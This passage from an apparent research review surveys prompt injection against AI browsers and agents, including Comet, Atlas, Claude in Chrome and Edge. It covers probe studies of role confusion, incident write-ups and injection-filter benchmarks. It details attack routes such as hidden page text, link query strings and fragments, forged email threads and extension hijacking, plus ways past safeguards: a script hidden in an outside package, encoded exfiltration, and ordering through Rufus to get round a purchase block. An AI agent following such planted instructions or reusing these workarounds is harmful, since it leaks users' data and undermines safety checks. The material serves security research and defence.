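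The researchers then took pairs of prompts that called for different tools. They copied part of Qwen's hidden state from one prompt to the other, taking only the part that lay along the direction separating instructions from data. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Copying the rest of the hidden state at those later layers changed it in only 4–7% of cases. The distinction between instructions and data therefore seems to influence Qwen's actions, but only some layers after a probe can first read it. However, both prompts in each pair were genuine requests, so the experiment did not swap an instruction for a piece of data.

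Other factors besides perceived role probably help determine whether an attack works. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal signals on two newer models, using 2,000 attacks on each. An adapted role probe, which measured resemblance to system text, separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.82 on one model and 0.80 on the other. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's task did better, at 0.95 and 0.89.

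### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

Following Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It may identify the text as tool output, which has no authority to give orders. Or it may recognise the text as resembling attacks it has memorised, for example because requests to upload password files were common in its safety training.

The difference shows when an attacker tries new wording. A model that perceives the role should ignore an order on a web page however it is phrased, because the phrasing doesn't change where the text came from. But a model that relies on memory should do well on familiar attacks and badly on unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues think current models rely on memory, because skilled human testers have broken models that scored almost perfectly on standard tests. This would also fit with Comet's rejection of a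 forged warning once Trail of Bits had corrected its spelling.

This evidence shows that models do not reliably perceive roles from tags, but it doesn't prove that their successes come from memory. A model that judges the source by style would also respond differently to different wordings, because rewording a command can make it sound more or less like the user. An agent might also refuse because uploading a password file has nothing to do with summarising an article.

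Memorisation also interferes with legitimate requests, because a model that treats every upload as a possible theft will hesitate when the real user asks for one. Resisting forged reasoning has a similar drawback. According to Ye and colleagues, the leading closed models can now mostly resist it, but they seem to do so by giving less weight to their own reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less useful guide to what they will do.

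### Different models rely on different clues

The probe experiments covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the wrapper experiment covered only one. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so low Toolness does not prove that the model has lost track of the real tag. Edelman and colleagues found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations detected imitations of the user more reliably than probes trained on single messages, as the original study's were. The exact Userness percentages therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

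Edelman and colleagues also tested newer commercial models. They gave each model tool results containing text that imitated the style and tags of a user message, then compared its response with what it did when the real user made the same request. The comparison is useful because a model may refuse a harmful request no matter who makes it. On a set of AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the attacker's requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from a tool. GPT-5.4 also treated the two sources similarly, at 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more, at 65.5% and 43.2%.

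In a second set of tests, the attacker's requests were everyday tasks that the models would normally perform. The imitations succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers let any characters through and a real tool might filter or escape some of them.

To see which clues mattered, Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a snippet came from a tool. In one version, they merged several real messages into one, so that the content suggested the wrong speaker without any forged tags. In the other, they put forged tags around random web text that did not sound like any particular speaker. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but forged tags did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content.

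Style is therefore not always the dominant clue, though it was in the four models that Ye and colleagues probed. The evidence better supports the broader claim that models infer a text's source from clues an attacker can forge. This claim also explains why training against one kind of clue may not help with another. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, it handled new examples of that kind well but was still fooled by forged tags in its own format. Training against forged tags gave no protection against misleading content.

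### Misperception or disobedience

A model might also correctly identify the source of a command and still obey the wrong party. Studies that look only at a model's answers cannot distinguish this from role confusion. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on pairs of incompatible requirements, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models met a single requirement 74.8–90.8% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6–45.8% of cases on average. They may have failed to identify which requirement came from the system message, or they may have identified it and still not followed it.

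Ye and colleagues used their probes on 160 prompts of this type. The balance between a prompt's system and user scores predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length. Perceived role explains some of these failures, but much remains unexplained.

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) offers some evidence that models recognize system instructions but fail to follow them. Zeng measured how the words of two conflicting instructions affected the first token of Llama-3.1-8B's answer. The instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of conflicts between system and user, compared with 16.4% of conflicts in which one instruction claimed to have majority support. Yet the model followed the majority far more often than it followed the system message. Zeng concludes that the model detected system-user conflicts more often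 but failed to resolve them correctly. This doesn't quite establish that the model identified the source of each instruction, because it could detect that two instructions were incompatible without identifying which one came from the system.

Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps at which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly identified the risk but took no precautions. Misperception alone can't easily explain those cases, although the agent didn't necessarily carry out the attack in them.

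Models can also make the right decision and then fail to act on it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to sort their errors into three groups: overlooking or misstating an instruction, choosing the wrong one to follow, and choosing correctly but giving an answer that doesn't match. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies a similar scheme to nine models and finds that mismatched answers were the largest group for eight of them. However, that analysis covers only responses that completed neither of the two competing tasks. A successful injection completes the attacker's task, so the result is weak evidence of how often each kind of error causes one.

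### A correctly labelled page can still deceive

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an attacker could mislead a model even if the model always knew which text came from a web page and never treated any of it as an order. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is not an instruction, and the agent needs it to do its job if it is true. But the agent may pay out money it shouldn't if the statement is false, and knowing that it came from an email isn't enough to tell whether it is true.

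Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to their doctor but not to their employer. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be passed on. An attacker can lie about any of these. On this view, role confusion is the special case in which the agent is wrong about the sender.

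The two researchers tested an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had permission only to read messages. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the attacker and rewrote its emails in response to the assistant's behaviour, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel attempts. The share of 150 scenarios in which the assistant sent an unauthorised email rose from 0.67% to 96.7%. The most common successful method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in a forwarded thread.

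In one sense these attacks support the role confusion account, since the assistant mistook a forged quotation for the user's own words. But correct tags alone would not have exposed the forgery, because people do forward threads that contain their own earlier messages, and a tool tag shows only that the quotation arrived in an email. Attacks that used persuasion without forged permission had less consistent results. They rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke its instructions and claimed that the user had agreed.

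Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a general argument about two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which a claim of permission is true and one in which an attacker has invented it. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. Reducing one error increases the other. The proof does not establish that such pairs always exist, and asking the user or checking a cryptographic signature can tell some of them apart. The argument therefore applies to what an agent can achieve by judgement alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also expresses doubt that separating instructions from data would be enough, because false data can still end up in an agent's tool calls.

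Misleading text can look ordinary. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 with notes written as routine workflow information. The notes did not impersonate the user or tell the agent to disregard its task. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide, and the guide listed an outside address that should receive the account's billing events. In the other, the user wanted only a summary, and a note said work was blocked until someone cleared an access review.

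The agents registered the address or approved the access in all 73 undefended runs. When harmless notes replaced the attacker's, they did neither in any of 92 runs. In the first scenario, the user had told the agent to rely on the guide, so even an agent that could perfectly tell who was speaking would not have identified the address as the attacker's.

Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks in the access scenario still succeeded. When the pages instead labelled the parties involved and used standard terms for granting access, only one in ten attacks succeeded with the same instruction.

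## The routes by which forged commands reach the model

In experiments, researchers can put the attacker's text straight into the model's context. An attacker on the open web has to reach it through a channel that the browser reads and outsiders can write to. Page text is the most obvious channel, but an AI browser also reads link addresses, incoming email, saved memories and messages between its own components. Some products treat text from these other channels as coming from the user, so a command that arrives through one of them may not need to imitate an internal command.

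### Page text that people don't see

An attacker can write forged commands on their own website and can often post them in comments on other people's sites. In the Comet demonstration they published on 20 August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When the user opened the post and pressed Comet's button for summarising the page, Comet passed the hidden text to its model with the rest of the page.

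The agent then opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It requested a one-time login code at a variant of Perplexity's web address, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the code and email address in a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account. The attacker needed no website or server because the instructions and the stolen data both passed through Reddit.

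Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July, two days after the report. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publication Brave learned that Perplexity hadn't fully fixed it.

Text can also reach the model as part of an image. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes text that was too faint for a person to notice but that Comet's model could read when the user took a screenshot and asked about it. Brave reported this flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, together with one it had reported on 20 August in another AI browser, Fellou. Asking Fellou to visit a page was enough to expose its model to the page's instructions. Brave's timeline records no fix for either product.

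Hidden text still worked in 2026. In May, Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents use the web, to summarise a page containing invisible instructions. The agent followed them to a form on another site, filled it in with the conversation so far and submitted it. In its written reasoning, the agent called the form "a secondary resource for the summarization process", so it apparently mistook the theft for part of the task. Mozilla confirmed the flaw a day after the report, and Brave verified the fix on 1 June.

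A web page's owner controls its title as well as its body text. Yashar and Shelev (2026), of the security firm Varonis, describe putting an instruction in a page's title in *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*. Comet's agent opened the site that the title specified. Perplexity fixed this while the two researchers were still studying the browser.

Yashar and Shelev also describe a way to reach people who would never visit the attacker's site themselves. The attacker publishes a page about something that no other site covers, such as an invented product. When a user asks about it, the agent's search leads to the attacker's page, and Comet loads it in a hidden tab.

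Particle.news reports that the security firm SPLX demonstrated cloaking, in which a website recognises AI software and serves it different content. A user who inspects the page, or even its code, may therefore not find the instructions that the agent received.

### Links that contain a request

Many AI products accept a prompt inside a link. The query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, usually passes details such as search terms to a website. If an AI browser reads a prompt from the query string, anyone who gets the user to click a link can submit a prompt in the user's name. This resembles cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a long-standing web security problem in which one site makes the user's browser send a command to another site where the user is logged in.

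The security firm LayerX demonstrated such an attack on Comet in 2025 and called it CometJacking. The attacker put instructions in the address of a link, and Comet treated them as the user's request. One click made the agent collect the contents of Gmail messages and details of calendar entries, encode the data, and send it to the attacker's server. The encoding got the data past Perplexity's checks for leaks. Perplexity first marked the report "Not Applicable", then fixed the flaw around February 2026.

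By April 2026, Comet had a rule against this kind of attack. Yashar and Shelev found that when a prompt arrives through the query string or from an outside site, Comet turns off the agent's tools, so the assistant can answer but can't navigate or act. Only prompts that start in the browser's own interface, such as the address bar, get full access to the tools. In their test, a link with a prompt in its query string could not trigger the tools. The rule works well because the browser can check how a prompt arrived without interpreting its wording.

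HashJack, which researchers at Cato Networks described in November 2025, uses a different part of the address, the fragment after the # sign. The fragment tells the browser which section of a page to show. The affected assistants received the full address as part of their context, so an attacker could add instructions to the fragment of a link to a real bank or newspaper without breaking into the site. The site's operator couldn't filter out the instructions because the browser doesn't send the fragment to the website.

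According to Ynetnews' *Researchers uncover flaw letting hackers hijack AI browser assistants via legitimate websites*, HashJack affected Gemini, Copilot and Comet, and could make an assistant show false information or steal data. Microsoft and Perplexity released fixes, while Google classified the behaviour as intended. A careful user might well have trusted a HashJack link, since it led to the site it appeared to.

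### The Atlas address bar

ChatGPT Atlas had a single bar for web addresses and requests to the agent, so the software had to determine which one the user had entered. In October 2025, the security firm NeuralTrust found a way to exploit this, as Particle.news also reports. An attacker could write a string that looked like a web address but contained a deliberate error and an instruction. If the user pasted it into the bar, Atlas couldn't read it as an address and instead treated it as a trusted request from the user, because the bar is where users type.

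This attack depends on the user pasting the string, so it is harder to carry out than hiding text on a page. But people paste links often, and they rarely read a long one to the end. Fortune (2025) describes another early attack on Atlas, in which buttons on a web page contained hidden commands to copy something to the clipboard. In principle, an attacker could combine the two attacks so that a user who meant to paste one link would paste the attacker's string instead.

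OpenAI responded to the early reports in general terms, referring Fortune to comments by its security chief, Dane Stuckey. He mentioned systems for detecting attack campaigns quickly, a logged-out mode and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites. These measures can limit the damage, but they don't change how the bar handles a malformed address. A stricter bar could show an error whenever a string resembles an address but fails to parse, though it would occasionally reject a genuine request.

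### Email, calendar invitations and social posts

Anyone can send a message to an email address, and the same is largely true of calendars that accept invitations from strangers. If an agent reads the user's inbox or calendar, an attacker can send it forged commands without getting the user to visit a particular page.

The security company Zenity demonstrated this at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 on five products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. It calls the attacks zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's message or follow a link. The victim still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the attacker's text, but an ordinary task such as summarising recent email can be enough.

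Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* gives the most detailed account. The researchers sent the victim an email that looked like an invitation to coffee but also contained hidden text, forged conversation turns and instructions inside an image. When the victim asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, it read the message and followed the instructions.

Claude in Chrome could run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in any site the user had open. The model refused scripts that openly fetched private data, so Zenity Labs put the harmful code in an outside software package and used the email to request only a random identifier from the package. The package returned the identifier but also read the inbox with the user's login and sent the contents to the attacker. Claude then wrote the summary the user had requested.

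Zenity Labs used the same access to share the victim's Google Drive files with the attacker and to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. To take over an account, the attacker requested a login or password reset, and the script read the resulting code in the victim's email. The underlying attack also worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

Zenity Labs sent Anthropic a first report on 27 December 2025, and it was "Closed as Informative" a month later. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed a second report as a duplicate, and Anthropic said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. According to Zenity Labs, the flaws still existed when it published its findings.

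The Atlas attacks began with a comment under a popular post on X. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that the user asked for something routine, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment sent the agent to the attacker's page, which directed it to WhatsApp's website. There the agent read the user's contact list and sent everyone on it a phishing message.

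In a second attack, the agent filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address. Atlas's safeguards stopped it from pressing the final purchase button but not from ordering another way, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

*Grand Theft Atlas*, by Zenity Labs, calls Atlas the most hardened AI browser Zenity had tested, with blocked pages and confirmation steps for sensitive actions. OpenAI acknowledged the report in January 2026, but SecurityWeek explains that there is no easy patch because the attack relies on the agent's basic ability to read one site and act on another. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to shut down on 9 August 2026, a few days after the talk.

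The Comet attack used a calendar invitation that looked like a real meeting request. It led the agent to files on the user's computer and to the password manager 1Password, if its extension was installed and unlocked. Zenity first disclosed the attack in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers after Perplexity Comet* (2026).

Particle.news's *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates the original report to 22 October 2025. Perplexity released a fix on 23 January 2026, Zenity got around it, and Perplexity patched the browser again in February. 1Password published an advisory and added stricter settings.

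According to Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, some vendors patched quickly and others treated the behaviour as intended. Zenity describes successful attacks on Claude and Atlas but doesn't report how often the attacks failed. Its accounts show that the routes existed in real products, but they can't be used to compare how likely each product was to follow the same text.

### Planted memories and browsing history

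Most of these attacks end when the task does, unless the attacker has already taken an account or shared files. An attack can last longer if the attacker puts text somewhere the agent will read later. LayerX found that a malicious link could write hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory, the notes the service keeps about a user between conversations. According to Particle.news, the link uses cross-site request forgery when a logged-in user clicks it, and the instructions then carry over to the user's other devices.

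Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes a related method that Zenity calls HistoryFixing. A website uses a 16-year-old browser trick to add false entries to the browsing history, and an agent that later searches the history treats them as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone deletes the history.

In both cases, the product stores the attacker's text under a label that suggests it came from the user. Olejnik observes in *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* that attacks on AI browsers depend on how the software interprets intent and which inputs the agent trusts. Stored text is especially hard to assess because the page or link it came from may no longer be in the context when the agent reads it.

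### How the assistant panel commands the browser

All the routes so far end with the model choosing an action. An attacker can also skip the model and send commands directly to the part of the browser that carries out such actions.

An ordinary web page can't control the browser that displays it. In many AI browsers, however, the model runs on the company's servers and the assistant panel is itself a web page, so the makers had to give that page a way to pass the model's commands to the browser. Yashar and Shelev traced how Comet does this. The browser comes with extensions that the user can't remove, including one that can click, type and read pages. When the model chooses an action, a page on perplexity.ai sends a message to this extension. The browser's main process delivers the message only if the page's origin is on a list of approved sites. The extension then carries out the action.

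The check establishes which site sent a message, but not who wrote the code that sent it. Attackers can sometimes run their own code inside someone else's site, which is known as cross-site scripting (XSS). XSS usually exposes only the affected site's data, but on an approved site it would give the attacker the agent's powers over the whole browser.

Other products had similar channels. Atlas let pages on OpenAI's domains pass commands to the browser engine. In Edge, a privileged internal page contained the Copilot website and accepted messages only from it.

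Yashar and Shelev simulated a compromised Copilot site and used it to read whatever page the user was viewing, as often as every few milliseconds, capturing the contents of a private code repository. When a user asked Copilot in the chat to open google.com, it replied that it couldn't navigate directly. The researchers opened the site by sending a message to the navigation tool, which was still available because the restriction applied only to the chat.

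The Edge test assumed that the attacker already controlled the trusted site, which is hard to achieve. Brave avoids much of the risk by loading the interface of its assistant, Leo, from files inside the browser, so a flaw in a remote website can't put an attacker's code in the panel. At the time of the study, Leo also had no agent tools for an attacker to hijack.

### BragJack and other attacks through extensions

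A browser extension is an easier way to put code in a trusted page. Many extensions that block advertisements or check spelling need permission to change web pages. Browsers allow this but don't let an extension control the browser itself or other extensions.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes how Chrome's Gemini panel broke that rule. The panel loaded the same Gemini web app that a user can open in a tab. An extension that altered the app in a tab gained no special powers. But Chrome gave the app access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone when it ran in the panel, and an extension could alter it there too. The user only had to open the panel. Google received the report on 23 October 2025 and released a fix in early January 2026.

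Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who had made the Chrome flaw public, then applied the idea to four more products. He called the research BragJack, and The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported it on 16 September. The extension needed two common permissions, to change web pages and to change network traffic. It used these to insert code into the web page from which each assistant receives commands, then sent commands as if it were the vendor.

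| Product | What the extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files and browsing history, take screenshots | Paid $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; paid $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | Paid $900 |
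| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | Paid $600 |

The payments are rewards for reporting the flaws. Only the Chrome and Edge flaws were entered in the public register of software vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2 out of 10. The results for the other three are known only from Forever Security's own account. All five attacks were demonstrations, and each required the attacker's extension to be running in the victim's browser already. Unit 42 points out that this is plausible, because criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to everyone who had them.

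Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" to distinguish it from prompt injection (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*). The extension gives the agent a complete set of instructions, for example to summarise the user's emails and send the summary out. In prompt injection, the model might still detect that an order came from a web page, but here the order arrives through the channel that genuine requests use. Even a model that always read its role tags correctly could not identify the order as forged from its source. The remedy has to come from the browser, which can stop extensions from altering the panel.

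Exploiting a separate flaw required even less access. In May 2026, CyberScoop reported LayerX's finding that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could pass hidden instructions to Claude's Chrome extension.

### How common injections are on the live web

All these cases come from researchers looking for flaws. To find out what website owners and attackers actually do, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

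They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and searched every page for them. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches, labelling similar ones in groups and checking unclear ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

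| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from AI use | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections had more than one aim, so the counts add up to more than the total. Of the 13 meant to obtain data, nine targeted the system's standing instructions and four targeted other secrets. Most of the rest were nuisances or defences. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, instructed the AI to return random numbers, and many others instructed it not to reuse the page's content.

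Site owners had placed 78.4% of the injections that the search found. Comments and other user contributions, the route used in the Reddit attack, accounted for only 1.4%. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the lines of data that a server sends along with a page. A browsing agent that reads the page's text or a screenshot would not normally receive them. These injections were mostly meant for crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, and not for AI browsers.

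The injections also tended to last. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the AI's task directly, but the search used phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it was bound to find mostly attacks of that kind. It would probably have missed a notice like the fake CAPTCHA that worked on Comet, which never told the agent to ignore anything.

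Common Crawl also contains few pages that require a login, so it leaves out email, calendars and much of social media, where the attacks of August 2026 began. The search would also have missed any site that serves hidden instructions only to AI agents. The 13 attempts at data theft are therefore a minimum, and the snapshot is now more than a year old. Khodayari and colleagues cite a later Google analysis, also based on Common Crawl, which found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

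## Why input filters miss these attacks

The most direct defence against all these routes is to check text before the model acts on it. An input filter does this with a classifier, a program that flags text containing a suspected prompt injection. The browser can then withhold the flagged text or warn the model. Developers like filters because they can add one without changing the model. Filters stop many crude attacks but miss others, and stricter filters block more harmless pages.

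### Where a filter sits and how it scores text

A filter can read the user's prompt, the content of a page as it loads, or the results of the agent's tools, which include emails, calendar entries and files as well as web pages. Perplexity's detector, BrowseSafe, reads tool results. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers mark every tool that might return outside text, and BrowseSafe runs a check each time the agent uses one. The check runs while the agent's model plans its next step, which hides most of the delay.

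The classifier scores the text by how closely it resembles the attacks in its training data. The filter flags any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Chen and colleagues tested a newer Perplexity detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pages converted to Markdown, a plain-text format. At one threshold, it caught about 94% of attacks and flagged 7.40% of harmless pages. At a higher threshold, it flagged only 0.88% of harmless pages but caught about 84% of attacks.

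Long pages are also harder to filter. BrowseSafe splits them into chunks, scores each chunk separately and blocks the whole page if it flags any of them. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless page of ten chunks would have a 9.6% chance of being blocked. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several chunks so that none of them looks suspicious alone. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

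When BrowseSafe flags a result, the software replaces it with a notice to the model about what happened. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, partly so that the agent can't repeat them in an answer and help the attacker improve the next version.

### Filters that read only the user's prompt

Many early filters were meant to stop jailbreaks, so they checked what the user typed. In the attacks on Comet, the user typed a harmless request for a summary, and the command arrived afterwards in the page, where a filter on the prompt could not detect it.

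Moving the filter to tool results solves this problem only if the filter covers every channel that carries outside text. A filter that reads only page bodies would miss commands in link fragments, page titles, browsing history and saved memories. BrowseSafe's approach has the same weakness, since a developer who wrongly considers a tool safe will leave it unmarked.

The filter also has to read the original text. Some tools return a page along with a summary written by a language model, and an attacker may be able to place an instruction where the summary will omit it. BrowseSafe therefore removes AI-written text and checks only the original.

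### Attacks without a telltale phrase

The simplest filter looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for such phrases and found 27,860 matches, fewer than half of which were real injections. Most of the others came from harmless material such as tutorials, documentation and news articles. This kind of filter also misses attacks like the fake CAPTCHA.

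Trained classifiers can learn subtler signs, but they also do best on obvious attacks. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 14,719 pages. They took text from real websites, generated new HTML around it, and added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. They then inserted attacks into some pages, varying the wording and position.

In tests of more than 20 detectors, the attacks that looked most like normal writing were the hardest to detect. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through. Across the detectors, it averaged about 85% for explicit commands, 78% for commands phrased as standard procedure and 75% for commands disguised as ordinary content. The attack's position in the page made a bigger difference. The average was 91.6% when the attack was in a hidden data attribute, a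 part of the HTML that browsers don't display, but 74.0% when a language model had worked it into a visible paragraph.

Attacks that used languages other than English had the lowest average of the eleven types, at 76.0%. The other averages ranged from 80.2% to 85.0%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors rely heavily on features of English.

BrowseSafe, which the researchers trained on three quarters of the collection, caught 84.1% of the attacks in the rest. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless pages, though its balanced accuracy implies a rate closer to 2% in this test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught around 80% when asked to act as detectors, but Sonnet took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one. PromptGuard-2, a small general-purpose filter from Meta, caught only 21–22%.

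OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that better classifiers will not be enough, because the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. In its example, an email that appears to follow up on a company restructuring lists some ordinary tasks and claims that the reader's AI assistant has permission to retrieve an employee's details and must submit them to a compliance system. When a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked 50% of the time.

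A filter could recognise this email as an attack only by detecting that the permission was false. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It gives no detection rates, but the results for disguised commands are consistent with its claim. OpenAI instead assumes that some deception will succeed and limits the damage, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can give. One such limit is Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send out information from the conversation.

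Deception can also get past the safeguards of finished products. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that an attack called BioShocking had made six AI browsers and extensions send a user's login credentials to an attacker. According to LayerX, which developed the attack, OpenAI fixed the flaw, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

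### Harm that depends on the task and on later steps

The same sentence can be a legitimate direction in one task and an attack in another. An agent should follow a page's request to enter an email address if the user wants to register for a conference, but not if the user only wanted a summary of the conference programme. A filter can't make this distinction if it sees the page but not the user's request, as was the case for Chen and colleagues' detectors.

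Giving the filter the user's request would let it catch some instructions unrelated to that request. This would help less when the attacker's instructions fit the user's task, as in the setup guide in Hossen's experiment. The filter would need information about who owned the attacker's address in that guide to flag it.

An attack may also become harmful only after the filter has run. The fake CAPTCHA redirected Comet's agent to Gmail only after the agent had accepted the notice. The user impersonation attack was split across two pages, and BrowseSafe checks each result separately.

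Zhang and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the page filter passes its score to a second filter that checks the agent's tool calls. If a page scored just below the threshold, the second filter would be stricter. They have not yet measured how much this helps.

### Different versions of the same page

A filter may also check a different version of the page from the one the agent receives. For example, it might read the HTML while the agent works from Markdown or a screenshot. A website that cloaks its content can also serve one page to a scanner and another to the agent. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released BrowseSafe++, a collection of injections from live websites, which they used to measure how the format affects detection.

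The researchers began with about 1.15 million suspect pages that a deployed browser agent had read. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice and kept the 58,036 pages on which at least four of the six votes found an injection. Another model replaced private details and rewrote the surrounding text, leaving the injection unchanged. The researchers removed many of these pages after further checks and added some from the original BrowseSafe collection.

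Each of the final 38,675 attacked pages has a copy that is identical except that it lacks the injection. The researchers rendered both versions as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and set aside 9,175 pairs for testing. Because the pages are paired, a detector can't score well merely by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks.

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on the remaining pairs. Its training used the usual penalty for misclassifying a page and a second one proportional to ln(1 + e^(*m* − *a* + *c*)), where *a* is the attacked page's score, *c* is the clean copy's score and *m* is a fixed margin. The second penalty shrinks as *a* rises above *c*, so the detector learns to respond to the injection itself.

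The table gives results, in per cent, for this detector and for four general-purpose models given a detection prompt. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy, F1 and false-alarm figures that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | HTML: attacks caught | HTML: false alarms | Markdown: attacks caught | Markdown: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.35 | 94 | 7.40 |
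| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.32 | 97 | 15.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 20.99 | 97 | 21.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.32 | 98 | 20.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.03 | 77 | 3.77 |

Three of the general-purpose models caught nearly all the attacks but flagged at least one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard best balanced catching attacks with avoiding false alarms, but its false-alarm rate on Markdown was more than five times its rate on HTML.

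In Markdown, detection fell by only 4.17 percentage points for explicit orders to ignore previous instructions, but by 13.69 to 15.91 points for three other types of injection, including role manipulation. Every version contained the full injection, so the drop must come from the text around it. One likely reason is that HTML shows which content a page hides.

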